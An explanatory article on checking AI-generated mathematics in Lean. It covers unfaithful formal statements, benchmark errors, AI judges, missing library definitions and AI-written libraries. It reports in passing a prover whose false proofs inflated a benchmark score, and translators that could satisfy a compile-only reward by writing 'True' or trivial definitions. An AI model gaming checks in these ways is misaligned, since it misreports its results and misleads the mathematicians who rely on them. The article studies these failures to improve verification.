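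Size is now a bigger obstacle than speed. One Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of more than a billion lines. De Moura says the current method of exporting a project for external kernels won't scale that far, and his team is working on a way to check only the parts that have changed.

The checks also help only if people run them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard wrote on Xena that by mid-November nobody had systematically run all the tests he recommends for AI-generated code, although he had no reason to think any would fail. By then, authors had retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

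### One certificate or millions of rewards

A false certificate can do serious damage, because other mathematicians may build on a theorem that isn't true. The Collatz "disproof" attracted immediate scrutiny because the claim was sensational, but a false lemma deep inside a proof of 13 million lines would attract none. A certificate concerns only one result, though, so its users can spend hours checking it with Comparator and several kernels. The proof also stays available, so if someone later finds a kernel bug, anyone can recheck the proof with the corrected checker.

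In training, by contrast, one false reward among millions has almost no effect, and random errors partly cancel out, as the experiments with flawed graders showed. A false proof is dangerous when the model can repeat it. Fixing Lean afterwards doesn't undo what the model has learned, so the developers might have to return to an earlier copy and train again. That would be expensive for a system like AlphaProof, whose main reinforcement learning cost roughly $4 million.

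Prevention takes much less work, since only accepted proofs need the stricter checks. The extra work is tiny on hard problems, where very few attempts succeed. It would be greater on easy problems, but developers could recheck a random sample and look for repeated tricks.

A model that has learned to cheat can still yield valid mathematics if someone checks its final output properly. After the audit, the DeepSeek prover with tree search still had 25 genuine PutnamBench solutions. Its false proofs wasted computing time and inflated its score, but they couldn't pass as theorems once Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms.

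## When the formal statement is not the one that was meant

On Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```lean
def FLT : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive and n is 3 or more. This version is false because it doesn't require the numbers to be positive. Lean's type of natural numbers, ℕ, includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition because the formula is well formed.

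This mistake would show up quickly, since Lean would reject every attempt to prove the statement. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof. The kernel can't check faithfulness, which is whether the formal statement means the same thing as the informal one, because it never receives the informal one.

### How translations go wrong

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort these errors by type. The main ones are:

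- **A missing hypothesis.** Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, describe a textbook statement that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. The AI translation didn't require the matrices to have inverses. Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has none as 0, so the set containing only the zero matrix is a counterexample.
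- **A dropped part.** A problem asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where the two sides are equal. The Lean version includes only the inequality.
- **The wrong domain.** A textbook theorem covers real and complex vector spaces. As Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, the version in the ProofNet benchmark covers only complex ones.
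- **Contradictory assumptions.** To say that N is the smallest period of a sequence, one benchmark statement assumed that no smaller number is a period. But 0 is smaller, and every sequence matches itself after a shift of 0. No sequence satisfies the assumptions, so the theorem is empty, and any conclusion follows from them.
- **Lean conventions.** Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero in Lean, so 2 − 3 = 0. The formula (a − b) + b = a therefore fails for a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3. Division by zero also gives 0.

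Some errors start as typos. If a translation misspells a variable, Lean can treat the misspelling as a new variable and still compile the file, so Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend turning this feature off. Other errors are already in the source. One benchmark problem gives a solution formula for x² + y² − 1 = 4xy with two variables swapped, so even a perfect translation would be false.

### Counting the errors in benchmarks

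Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for known hazards, and ran them on 13 published versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The programs issued 4,833 warnings. For 398 of these, a machine-checkable certificate confirmed a defect, for example by giving a counterexample or showing that the assumptions contradict each other.

Dividing either number by 10,000 would not give an error rate. The 13 versions include seven of MiniF2F, so one bad problem can count several times. A warning often means only that the program couldn't rule out a division by zero that another part of the statement rules out. A language model that reviewed the warnings about the ProverBench benchmark dismissed about a third of them. Half of the certified defects concern claims that ProverBench's files assume without proof. A prover could cite such a claim instead of proving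 it, but the claim isn't necessarily mistranslated. The programs also miss many errors, because they don't compare the Lean code with the original problem.

Language models can compare a formal statement with the intended one, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct.

People can also misjudge formal statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues criticize a ProofNet statement for omitting the assumption that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets a linear map's null space only at zero and that the map sends onto its whole range. Such a subspace also exists in infinite dimensions, given the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's standard axioms. The theorem is therefore true without the assumption, and more general than the textbook's.

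Defective statements can raise or lower a benchmark score. The team corrected 20 unprovable statements, after which DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter prover solved three of them and an 8-billion-parameter Kimina prover solved two. Neither had solved any before. Statements that are weaker than the original problem raise scores instead. ProofNet contains some of these, and the provers' scores fell on a human-repaired version.

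### Code that compiles and code that is faithful

*Beyond Compilation* measures how often AI translations are faithful. Zhang and colleagues took 227 statements from four university textbooks on algebra, topology, and real and complex analysis, and had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate them. The agent could search for Mathlib definitions, request a draft from a specialized translation model and test its code in Lean. Its code compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% of its translations also passed a test of faithfulness.

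For that test, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro compared each translation with the original and graded it from 0 to 10. A translation passed if it compiled and both models gave it at least 9. Three people then reviewed all 67 translations that had compiled but failed. A majority of the reviewers found real errors in 54 and judged the other 13 faithful. Separately, an expert confirmed that 67 of 70 translations that had passed were faithful. These audits suggest that about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful.

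One of the 54 errors was in a theorem about when a function g has a logarithm. The theorem requires g to turn every loop into a loop that can shrink to a point without crossing zero. The Lean version required only that, for every loop, some shrinkable loop exists. A loop that never leaves its starting point always qualifies, so the condition was always true.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the agent with different sets of tools. Giving GPT-5.2 only Lean's feedback had a large effect:

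| | No tools | Lean feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | 54 | 203 |
| Compiled and passed the faithfulness test | 45 | 127 |
| Compiled but failed it | 9 | 76 |

Feedback nearly tripled the number of faithful translations, but it increased the number of plausible but wrong ones even more. An error message shows that the code is malformed, not what it should mean, and changing the claim can remove the error. Among runs with feedback, 82.9% of those that took one or two steps produced a faithful translation, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements probably take more steps, so the repairs may not fully explain the difference.

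Newer models do much better. Given one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra produced translations that compiled for 94.3% of the statements, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 96.0%. GPT-5.2, the only judge this time, accepted 83.3% of each model's translations, compared with 20.7% of its own under the same conditions. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training.

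### How far to trust the judges

The newer models' true rate is probably higher than 83%. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2. They found translation errors in only four and attributed the other 50 rejections to mistakes by GPT-5.2, defective textbook statements, or both. Lean also proved nine pairs of translations equivalent that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, which is evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers' judgment. However, Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and in a trial on translations that people had already labelled, the review missed about one error in six. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted.

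A judge's rejections become less reliable as translators improve. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 300 of 1,000 translations are bad, it rejects 270 bad ones and 70 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are right. If only 10 are bad, the same judge rejects 9 bad ones and 99 good ones, so only 8% of its rejections are right.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. On a random sample of translations by *Aristotle*, the two-judge test agreed with the majority of three reviewers in 54 of 59 cases. Any two reviewers agreed in 76% to 91% of cases. For the statement about matrices, the three gave grades of 10, 5 and 2.

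An overall verdict is also easier to get right than a full list of errors. Feng and colleagues had experts link the phrases of 460 informal statements to the matching Lean code and mark every mismatch. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at locating mismatches, found all of them in only 34.3% of the faulty translations, and in 4.5% of those with two or more mismatches. In another test, the team withheld the surrounding text, which left 85 statements open to more than one reading. The best model recognized only 28.2% of these as impossible to judge and tended to give a definite verdict on the rest. This failure matters because textbooks often define a symbol many pages before they use it.

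### Comparing statements by proof

Lean can help with the comparison if someone has already written a correct formal version. *ShadowBench* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) breaks each correct version into simpler theorems that together are equivalent to it. If a theorem says that A implies both B and C, the simpler theorems are "A implies B" and "A implies C". To pass, a translation must let Lean derive each simpler theorem from it, which catches missing conclusions. Lean must also be able to derive the translation from all the simpler theorems together, which catches unwanted additions.

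In logic, any two true theorems imply each other, even if they are unrelated. The checks avoid this problem by using proofs prepared in advance. Most of these proofs are a single step, and they are unlikely to work for an unrelated theorem.

*ShadowBench* has 178 problems at postgraduate to research level, and a system must translate both the theorem and its proof. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and an added set of Lean tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems, but only 11.2% passed. These pass/fail results matched expert judgments 98.8% of the time, so the method is good for testing translators, but it can't be used to check a new theorem that has no trusted formal version.

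*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a method for checking whether a formal statement matches the informal theorem. A language model reads the informal theorem and proposes claims that should follow from it, along with claims that should not. The method translates these claims into Lean and tests them against the formal statement. On a benchmark with known errors, it caught 89.6% of the unfaithful statements, compared with 63.3% for a language model acting as judge, and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful ones. Its weakness is that the test claims are also AI translations, so they can contain the same misunderstanding as the formal statement.

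### What a wrong statement does to training

As AlphaProof's training shows, a prover can practise on a mistranslated problem by proving or disproving it. Theorems with contradictory assumptions are worse, because even the strictest checks will accept a proof that uses the contradiction and ignores the conclusion, and the model is rewarded for it. With enough of these statements in training, the model could learn to look for contradictions before attempting the intended proof. A filter like the one used for DeepSeek's first prover catches only the contradictions that a model manages to prove.

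A translator, by contrast, can't learn to translate faithfully from Lean's feedback alone. If it is rewarded whenever its code compiles, it can translate every theorem as `True`. Zhang and colleagues found such placeholders among the errors of the systems they tested, along with statements that are true whatever the variables mean. Rewarding only statements that a prover can prove wouldn't help, since `True` is trivial to prove. The reward has to measure whether the translation preserves the theorem's meaning, and if an AI judges that, its errors become errors in training. Mohammad and Sheikh used their test's score to choose among a translator's candidate outputs, which reduced the rate of unfaithful ones by 47%.

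### Provers that expose bad statements

A claimed discovery holds only if the formal statement is at least as strong as the intended one. *Aristotle* proved a version of Erdős problem 124, but according to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, that version was weaker than the one Erdős intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the proof turned out to be trivial.

Meta's h1 exposed several errors in *Formal Conjectures* by disproving the statements as written. Moalla and colleagues report that one was a version of the Poincaré conjecture with a missing hypothesis. The original conjecture says that a three-dimensional space is equivalent to a sphere if it is compact (roughly, finite in extent) and has no boundary, and if every loop in it can be shrunk to a point. Grigori Perelman proved it in the early 2000s. All of these conditions are needed; without compactness, for example, ordinary flat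 space would be a counterexample. A short disproof of such a conjecture is therefore a strong sign that someone has misstated it.

To have a disproof accepted, h1 must prove the negation of the entire statement, including its assumptions. In its detailed instructions, the team tells the model to attempt this only if it has a concrete counterexample or a rigorous argument, and never because proving the original statement seems too hard. People have since corrected most of the misstatements that h1 found.

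A prover's failure on a problem can also be a sign that the formal statement is wrong. In its main run on PutnamBench, h1 failed on two of the 672 problems. The benchmark's maintainers then corrected several statements, including one of these two, a problem from 2013. On the corrected version, seven of eight new attempts succeeded.

This kind of detection works only when the misstated version is false, unprovable or suspiciously easy. If the formal statement is a true and difficult theorem that differs slightly from the intended one, a proof of it looks exactly like a real solution.

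### Papers that claim more than their Lean files

A Lean file can also accurately state a theorem other than the paper's main one. Of the theorems that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the Lean work was complete.

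One of the papers claims to prove the general case of Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean file is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls even that impressive, but anyone who saw a Lean file beside the paper might assume Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

OpenAI's December 2026 release on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture shows a different gap. The conjecture says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere can be matched one-to-one with that sphere in a way that is smooth in both directions. OpenAI's model disproved it, and the Lean theorem states exactly that the conjecture is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six accompanying papers go further. For example, they claim that there are infinitely many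 counterexamples, which the Lean theorem doesn't cover.

The Lean proof also takes a different route from the lead paper. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that the lead paper's argument, which uses tools Morrison helped develop, has no Lean proof yet. Because the existing Lean proof doesn't depend on that argument, the disproof would stand even if the argument contained a mistake, but the Lean check can't be used as evidence that the argument is correct.

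### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard sets out four questions to ask when someone says that Lean has checked a theorem, especially if AI wrote the code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four. In substance, they are:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

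Software can largely handle the last three. A user can compile the code in a sandbox, use Comparator to check the proof against a separately written statement, and recheck the proof with other kernels. These steps don't detect errors in the separately written statement itself.

Answering the first question requires someone who knows both Lean and the subject. They must find the theorem in the Lean file that corresponds to the paper's claim, compare the assumptions and conclusions, and check the definitions behind every term. Buzzard says this is usually easy for an expert, who would immediately spot the error in his version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It is much harder when the statement depends on thousands of lines of new definitions.

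## Missing definitions and the limits of the mathematical library

Lean can only check statements about objects that someone has defined in Lean, and most definitions rest on earlier ones. For example, stating a theorem about cuspidal automorphic representations requires a definition of automorphic representations, which requires automorphic forms, which require reductive groups, which require unipotent subgroups. Proofs also depend on the library, because they can cite only theorems that already have a formal proof. A prover has to prove any other fact it needs, including those that a textbook would mention in half a sentence.

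*MathAtlas* (Patel, Arias and colleagues, 2026) measured how long these chains are. The researchers used AI to extract about 52,000 definitions, theorems and other items from 103 graduate textbooks and to link each one to the definitions it uses. On average, the longest chain beneath an item has 30 steps. The average is about 50 in books on Lie algebras and quantum groups, but about 6 in books on set theory and logic.

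### What Mathlib covers

In October 2026, Mathlib contained nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions in 2.5 million lines of code, according to Hales. More than 700 people had contributed to it. Algebra is one of its strengths. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the FATE-H and FATE-X benchmarks, calls Lean's algebra libraries a solid foundation for research-level questions. Mathlib also reaches graduate level in many other fields. *FormalProofBench* (2026) has 200 problems from areas that include measure theory, functional analysis, number theory, probability and logic, and all of them can be stated and proved with the existing Mathlib. Because the benchmark excludes every problem that Mathlib couldn't handle, its scores don't show how often a missing definition would stop a prover.

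Kevin Buzzard's group went through about 250 recent papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and wrote down the definitions that Mathlib lacked. Buzzard posted a list of about 100 in *O(1000) definitions for Annals* (2026), a forum discussion that Johan Commelin started in February. The list included knots, Riemannian and symplectic geometry, Chern classes, algebraic stacks, automorphic representations, Markov chains and the Ising model of magnetism. Each missing definition was needed for fewer than 20 of the papers, so adding any one of them would not have helped much. Mathlib also had gaps in combinatorics, where AlphaProof Nexus did well on open problems. Others in the discussion pointed out that it had no flows, cuts or edge colourings of graphs, which are undergraduate topics.

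Buzzard estimated that fewer than 1,000 key definitions would be enough to state most modern theorems. Commelin had guessed at least ten times as many. Commelin argued that if Mathlib, which already had 124,201 definitions, were missing only 1,000, it would be 99% complete, when it felt more like 10% or less. They disagreed partly about what to count. Another participant estimated that one entry on Buzzard's list, a modern form of K-theory, might need 100 intermediate definitions. Joseph Myers suggested at least 10,000 for mathematics as a whole, since covering it would take more than 100 graduate textbooks, each with more than 100 definitions of its own.

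### What a missing definition costs a prover

The clearest measurement comes from StochBench, a benchmark of 450 theorems about random processes. Some of them, called direct targets, use definitions that Mathlib or the benchmark provides. The others, called abstracted targets, concern objects that Mathlib doesn't define, so the statement describes the object by assumptions. Without a definition of a Poisson process, for instance, a statement could begin by assuming a random count with independent increments that follow the Poisson distribution. Ganguly and colleagues ran Eureka on all 450:

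| Type of target | Proved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 111 of 114 | 97.4% |
| Abstracted | 243 of 336 | 72.3% |

Of the 96 failures, 93 were on abstracted targets. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that missing definitions probably explain most of the gap. This is likely because a library definition comes with theorems about it, whereas a list of assumptions comes with none.

However, the two groups contain different theorems, and the abstracted ones may be harder. People tend to formalize basic objects first, so the objects still missing are often more advanced. Some abstracted statements may also be unprovable because they leave out a necessary assumption. Eureka spent an hour trying to disprove each unsolved target and disproved two, both abstracted. Others could still be unprovable, because a disproof usually requires constructing an object that meets all the assumptions, which is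 difficult when the library lacks the relevant theory.

Taylor, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TaoBench*, made a better-controlled comparison by stating the same problems in two ways. They took 150 exercises from Terence Tao's Lean version of the textbook *Analysis I*, which builds many basic concepts from scratch for teaching purposes. They then rewrote each exercise with Mathlib's definitions. Human reviewers found problems in 33 of the rewritten statements and corrected them. The specialized provers had 128 attempts per problem and the general models had eight:

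| Model | Solved with Mathlib's definitions | Solved with Tao's definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 109 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 7 billion parameters | 104 | 62 |
| Kimina-Prover, 8 billion parameters | 75 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 105 | 71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 97 | 78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91 | 69 |

The mathematics is the same in both columns, so harder mathematics can't explain the drop. But the experiment doesn't separate two other causes. The models were less familiar with Tao's definitions, and they couldn't use Mathlib's theorems about the standard versions. Taylor and colleagues gave them only the material needed to state each exercise, without further lemmas that might have helped prove it. All six models date from 2025, and the drop may be smaller for newer ones.

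### Invented theorems in 2025 and the scores of 2026

A prover can also fail because it has not learned what the library contains. In November 2025, the best models in the FATE study solved 3% of FATE-H and none of FATE-X, with 64 attempts per problem. The models did much better at informal mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, gave a correct argument in ordinary language for 71% of the FATE-H problems on a single attempt, but produced no valid Lean proof of any of them.

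Jiang and colleagues had experts examine the attempts in which the informal argument was right and the Lean code was wrong:

| Error | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused Mathlib theorems and definitions | 70 of 71 | 35 of 39 |
| Mistakes in Lean's syntax, types or proof structure | 70 of 71 | 36 of 39 |
| Lean proof didn't follow the informal argument | 0 of 71 | 3 of 39 |

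Most attempts contained both common errors. The models cited theorems under plausible names that Mathlib doesn't use, and they cited real theorems with the wrong assumptions. They had no search tool and no chance to correct their code.

A year later, these weaknesses had mostly stopped mattering on the same benchmark. Meta's h1, which lets a model search Mathlib and read Lean's errors, solved 90 of the 100 FATE-X problems with GPT-5.6 Sol. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in algebra had solved 21% in ordinary language, though they had only two and a half hours for five problems from FATE-H and FATE-X. The models had also improved, so search and feedback don't explain all of the gain.

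In 38 of the FATE-X problems, people had to add definitions that Mathlib lacked for concepts such as Gorenstein rings, with an average of 2.4 per problem. Since h1 failed on only ten problems, it must have solved at least 28 of these 38. A small gap in the library is therefore no longer a serious barrier if someone supplies the definitions. In 2025, models rarely wrote the lemmas that such definitions need. *AutoformBench* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, now tells its agents that building missing theory is part of the task. It also tells any agent that gives up before using a tenth of its budget to keep working.

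### Two statements with missing foundations

Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines to state in Lean because it only involves whole numbers and powers. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, is far harder to state. It is roughly the claim that certain topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes inside it that polynomials also define. Stating it requires the cycle class map, which takes a smaller shape to the feature it produces, and Mathlib doesn't have that map. Buzzard reported on Xena in November 2026 that a version proposed for the *Formal Conjectures* collection relied on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Checking that this version really is the Hodge conjecture requires understanding the definitions in those lines.

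The classification of finite simple groups has the same problem, although it already has a formal proof. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem says that each one belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a complete Lean proof of about 43.1 million lines in 24 days. The work turned up 34 noteworthy places where the published argument needed repair, and many minor errors.

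Stating the classification of finite simple groups requires defining every family and every sporadic group. Van Doorn's *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (2019) presented a human-written Lean statement that used a special axiom to skip any proofs. Axiom's statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from the library, and Buzzard counts about 5,600 of them as crucial because they contain the definitions. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

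### Libraries written by AI

Human formalization is slow and expensive. Asher (2026) notes in *Formalize everything, now!* that Buzzard's five-year project on Fermat's Last Theorem had a grant of about £934,000 and aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. If AI can write the missing definitions and theorems, Mathlib's gaps need not limit provers for long.

Several projects are using AI to formalize existing mathematics on a large scale. Hales reports that in May 2026 a group at Meta used AI to formalize a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks in a project called ATLAS. In September, Jared Lichtman launched the Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which aims to translate all known mathematics into formal code. Asher supports the project, arguing that AI translation now works at scale.

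In Tau Ceti, mathematicians write and review roadmaps of what to formalize, AI agents write the code, and other AI agents review it. The reviewing agents follow human-written instructions to look for mistranslations, empty statements and proofs that only move a difficulty elsewhere. The library follows Mathlib's design decisions, and Mathlib's contributors can adopt and improve Tau Ceti's code. Tau Ceti has produced results outside group theory, including the Lean proof of Green's theorem, which the list *Formalizing 100 Theorems* credits to its contributors.

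The largest of these libraries so far is Axiom's formalization of the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* puts the formalization at 16 million lines, more than six times the size of Mathlib. The library covers algebraic stacks, one of the gaps on Buzzard's February list, and labels connect each Lean declaration to the original text. Axiom released it on November 4. Its value will depend on whether others manage to build on it.

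Earlier AI-written proof code has a poor record of reuse. According to Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, the company Math, Inc. used AI to complete a formal proof of the best way to pack spheres in eight dimensions. The people who had started the project tried to clean up the code, but found it more trouble than it was worth, so they discarded it and rewrote it with plenty of help from AI. Avigad and colleagues also expect little further use for the 13 million lines that prove Fermat's Last Theorem. They still support formalizing mathematics, and Alonso (2026), reviewing their post in *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right*, reports that they think it may be possible to formalize most of it within three years. They object to doing it quickly and badly, which they believe would be worse than not doing it.

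### Why definitions are harder to check than proofs

The kernel can tell whether a proof establishes a statement, but a definition doesn't claim anything that the kernel could find false. It only has to be well formed. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model told to make a file compile may replace a definition with a trivial one. Their example is the definition of a Cauchy sequence, one whose terms eventually all stay as close together as you like. For real numbers, a correct version is:

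```lean
def IsCauchy (a : ℕ → ℝ) : Prop :=
  ∀ ε : ℝ, ε > 0 → ∃ N : ℕ,
    ∀ m n : ℕ, m ≥ N → n ≥ N → |a m - a n| < ε
```

The trivial version has `True` in place of the last two lines, which makes every sequence a Cauchy sequence. Lean accepts both definitions. A subtler mistake is to compare each term only with the next one. The sums 1, 1 + 1/2, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on pass that test because the steps between them shrink toward zero, but they grow without limit.

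The usual remedy is to prove theorems that should hold if the definition is right:

| Expected theorem | `True` | Next term only | Correct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every convergent sequence is Cauchy | holds | holds | holds |
| The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is not Cauchy | fails | holds | holds |
| Every Cauchy sequence of real numbers converges | fails | fails | holds |

Some theorems test a definition much better than others. The first theorem can't detect either mistake, while the third detects both. Together, the theorems confirm the definition of a Cauchy sequence for real numbers, because they imply that a sequence satisfies it exactly when the sequence converges. But this only works if the library's definition of convergence is correct, so the checking has to start from definitions that people already trust.

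The same reasoning explains why Buzzard calls Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the classification is right. Suppose the library had defined the wrong group in place of one of the sporadic groups. The real one would still be finite and simple but would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. An extra entry is harder to detect. Van Doorn's version of the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list, which stays true if the list also contains groups that don't belong there. In the extreme case, a definition so loose that every group satisfied it would make the theorem trivial.

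Theorems about the individual groups can catch such mistakes. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, constructs eight of the families and 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, and proves that they are simple and have the expected number of elements. Two of the families contain different groups of the same size, so Höhn tells these apart by counting types of involution, a symmetry that cancels itself when applied twice. These results would be evidence for Tau Ceti's definitions only if someone also proved that both sets of definitions describe the same groups.

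A definition can also be correct but of little use. In the *Annals* discussion, David Holmes said that defining an abelian scheme, a basic object in algebraic geometry, was very easy, but proving that its group operation is commutative was not. Kim Morrison made a similar point about knots. Mathematicians describe a knot as a closed curve in space or as a diagram on a grid, and switch freely between the two. A formal library needs a proof that the descriptions agree, which Morrison called a big project.

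Successful compilation is as poor a reward signal for definitions as it is for translated statements. A training program could instead reward definitions that let a prover establish the expected theorems, but someone has to choose those theorems. Textbooks contain them for familiar concepts, but nobody has yet written them for a concept the model has just invented.

Models have also been weaker at translating definitions than at translating competition problems. In tests by Patel and colleagues, the best setup produced Lean code that compiled and was judged faithful for 16.7% of textbook definitions. On the 700 items with the deepest chains of prerequisites, the best rate was 2.6%. The tests used fairly small open models without feedback from Lean, and the judge was a language model, so the drop on deeper material is more informative than the rates themselves, which don't describe the best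 systems of late 2026.

### The cost of human review

Mathlib avoids many of these problems because people review every addition for both design and correctness. This review takes far longer than writing the code. In the *Annals* discussion, Joël Riou offered to produce a definition of the higher K-groups of a ring within a few hours, but warned that getting it into Mathlib might take much longer. Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) describe how the library's maintainers try to avoid being overloaded, for example by using programs that flag common mistakes for contributors before a person reads the code.

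Even checking that formal statements have the intended meaning takes time. For the FATE benchmarks, two reviewers each spent more than 20 hours on 200 statements, or at least 12 minutes of combined work per statement, even though most of the statements used definitions that Mathlib's reviewers had already checked.

Reviewers of AI-written mathematics can skip the proofs, which the kernel checks, and read only the statements and the definitions behind them. For the classification, that reduces 43.1 million lines to about 5,600. If the same proportion held for a trillion lines, people would have to read about 130 million, and probably more for a library, which contains more definitions per line than a single long proof. Tau Ceti's founders accept that AI-written definitions are "a priori, untrustworthy". They are working on tools for auditing long chains of definitions quickly, and expect most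 of the trust to come later, as more theorems build on the definitions and connect them to the rest of mathematics.

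## Correct proofs that add little understanding

Even with a sound kernel, a faithful statement and correct definitions, Lean's verdict carries no information about whether a proof is worth reading. Here are three ways to prove that 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050:

- Have a computer add up the numbers.
- Use induction. The sum of the numbers from 1 to n is n(n + 1)/2 when n is 1, and if the formula holds for one n, it holds for the next.
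- Write the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row, and from 100 to 1 in a row underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows total 10,100 and one row totals half of that.

The pairing proof shows where the formula comes from. The induction proof requires knowing the formula in advance, and the calculation contains no formula. Lean accepts all three proofs, so each earns a reward of 1. If all three appeared in one GRPO group, they would get the same advantage, so training would mostly reinforce whichever kind the model already writes most often.

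A system rewarded only for checked proofs gets no reward for a good question, a useful definition or a clear explanation. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count choosing questions and developing definitions and conjectures as parts of research. They also point out that a checked proof isn't necessarily a new contribution.

### What mathematicians mean by understanding

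In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when their work helps people "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". His example was the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map without neighbouring regions matching. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, and the proof caused much controversy. Thurston thought that people objected because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and that few people doubted it.

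Thurston also lists seven ways to think about the derivative of a function, including the slope of a tangent line, the speed of a moving object and the best straight-line approximation near a point. He says the differences between them start to disappear once someone turns them into precise definitions. A formal library can therefore contain a correct definition of the derivative but omit most of what a student has to learn about it.

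Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of Thurston's power should be careful about generalizing from his own experience. Hanna and Larvor's *As Thurston Says* reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable, so quoting a famous mathematician doesn't settle what proofs are for.

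Thurston proposed no test for understanding, but his essay and the later debate suggest some signs to look for:

- Other people use the method to prove different theorems.
- Later proofs of the same theorem get shorter, until one fits in a textbook.
- The proof leads to questions that nobody had asked.
- People who have studied the proof can explain its main idea to a colleague. Within a subfield, according to Thurston, this often takes only minutes, even if the written version runs to 15 or 20 pages.

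Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests a further test, which is to ask whether the origin of each new idea in an explanation is clear. Sanderson, who makes videos that explain mathematics, wants universities to give credit for "motivated explanations", which show how someone could think of an idea. A formal proof of Euclid's theorem on primes can introduce n! + 1 without comment, but a motivated explanation would start from the need for a number that no prime up to n divides. Sanderson accepts that his test doesn't give a strict yes or no, and writes that "there will never be Lean for motivated explanations".

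### The Fields medallists' declaration and its critics

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) appeared in September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. It contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They say that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark, because solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

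According to the declaration, a solution to a famous problem used to be a certain sign of new insights, and mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying it until students could learn it from a textbook. AI systems can now produce the solution without the rest of this process. The declaration warns that companies often announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. It also says that AI could improve understanding, depending on how people use it.

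The declaration's signatories fear that companies will maximize the number of solved problems at the expense of understanding. This argument resembles the earlier one about flawed rewards in training.

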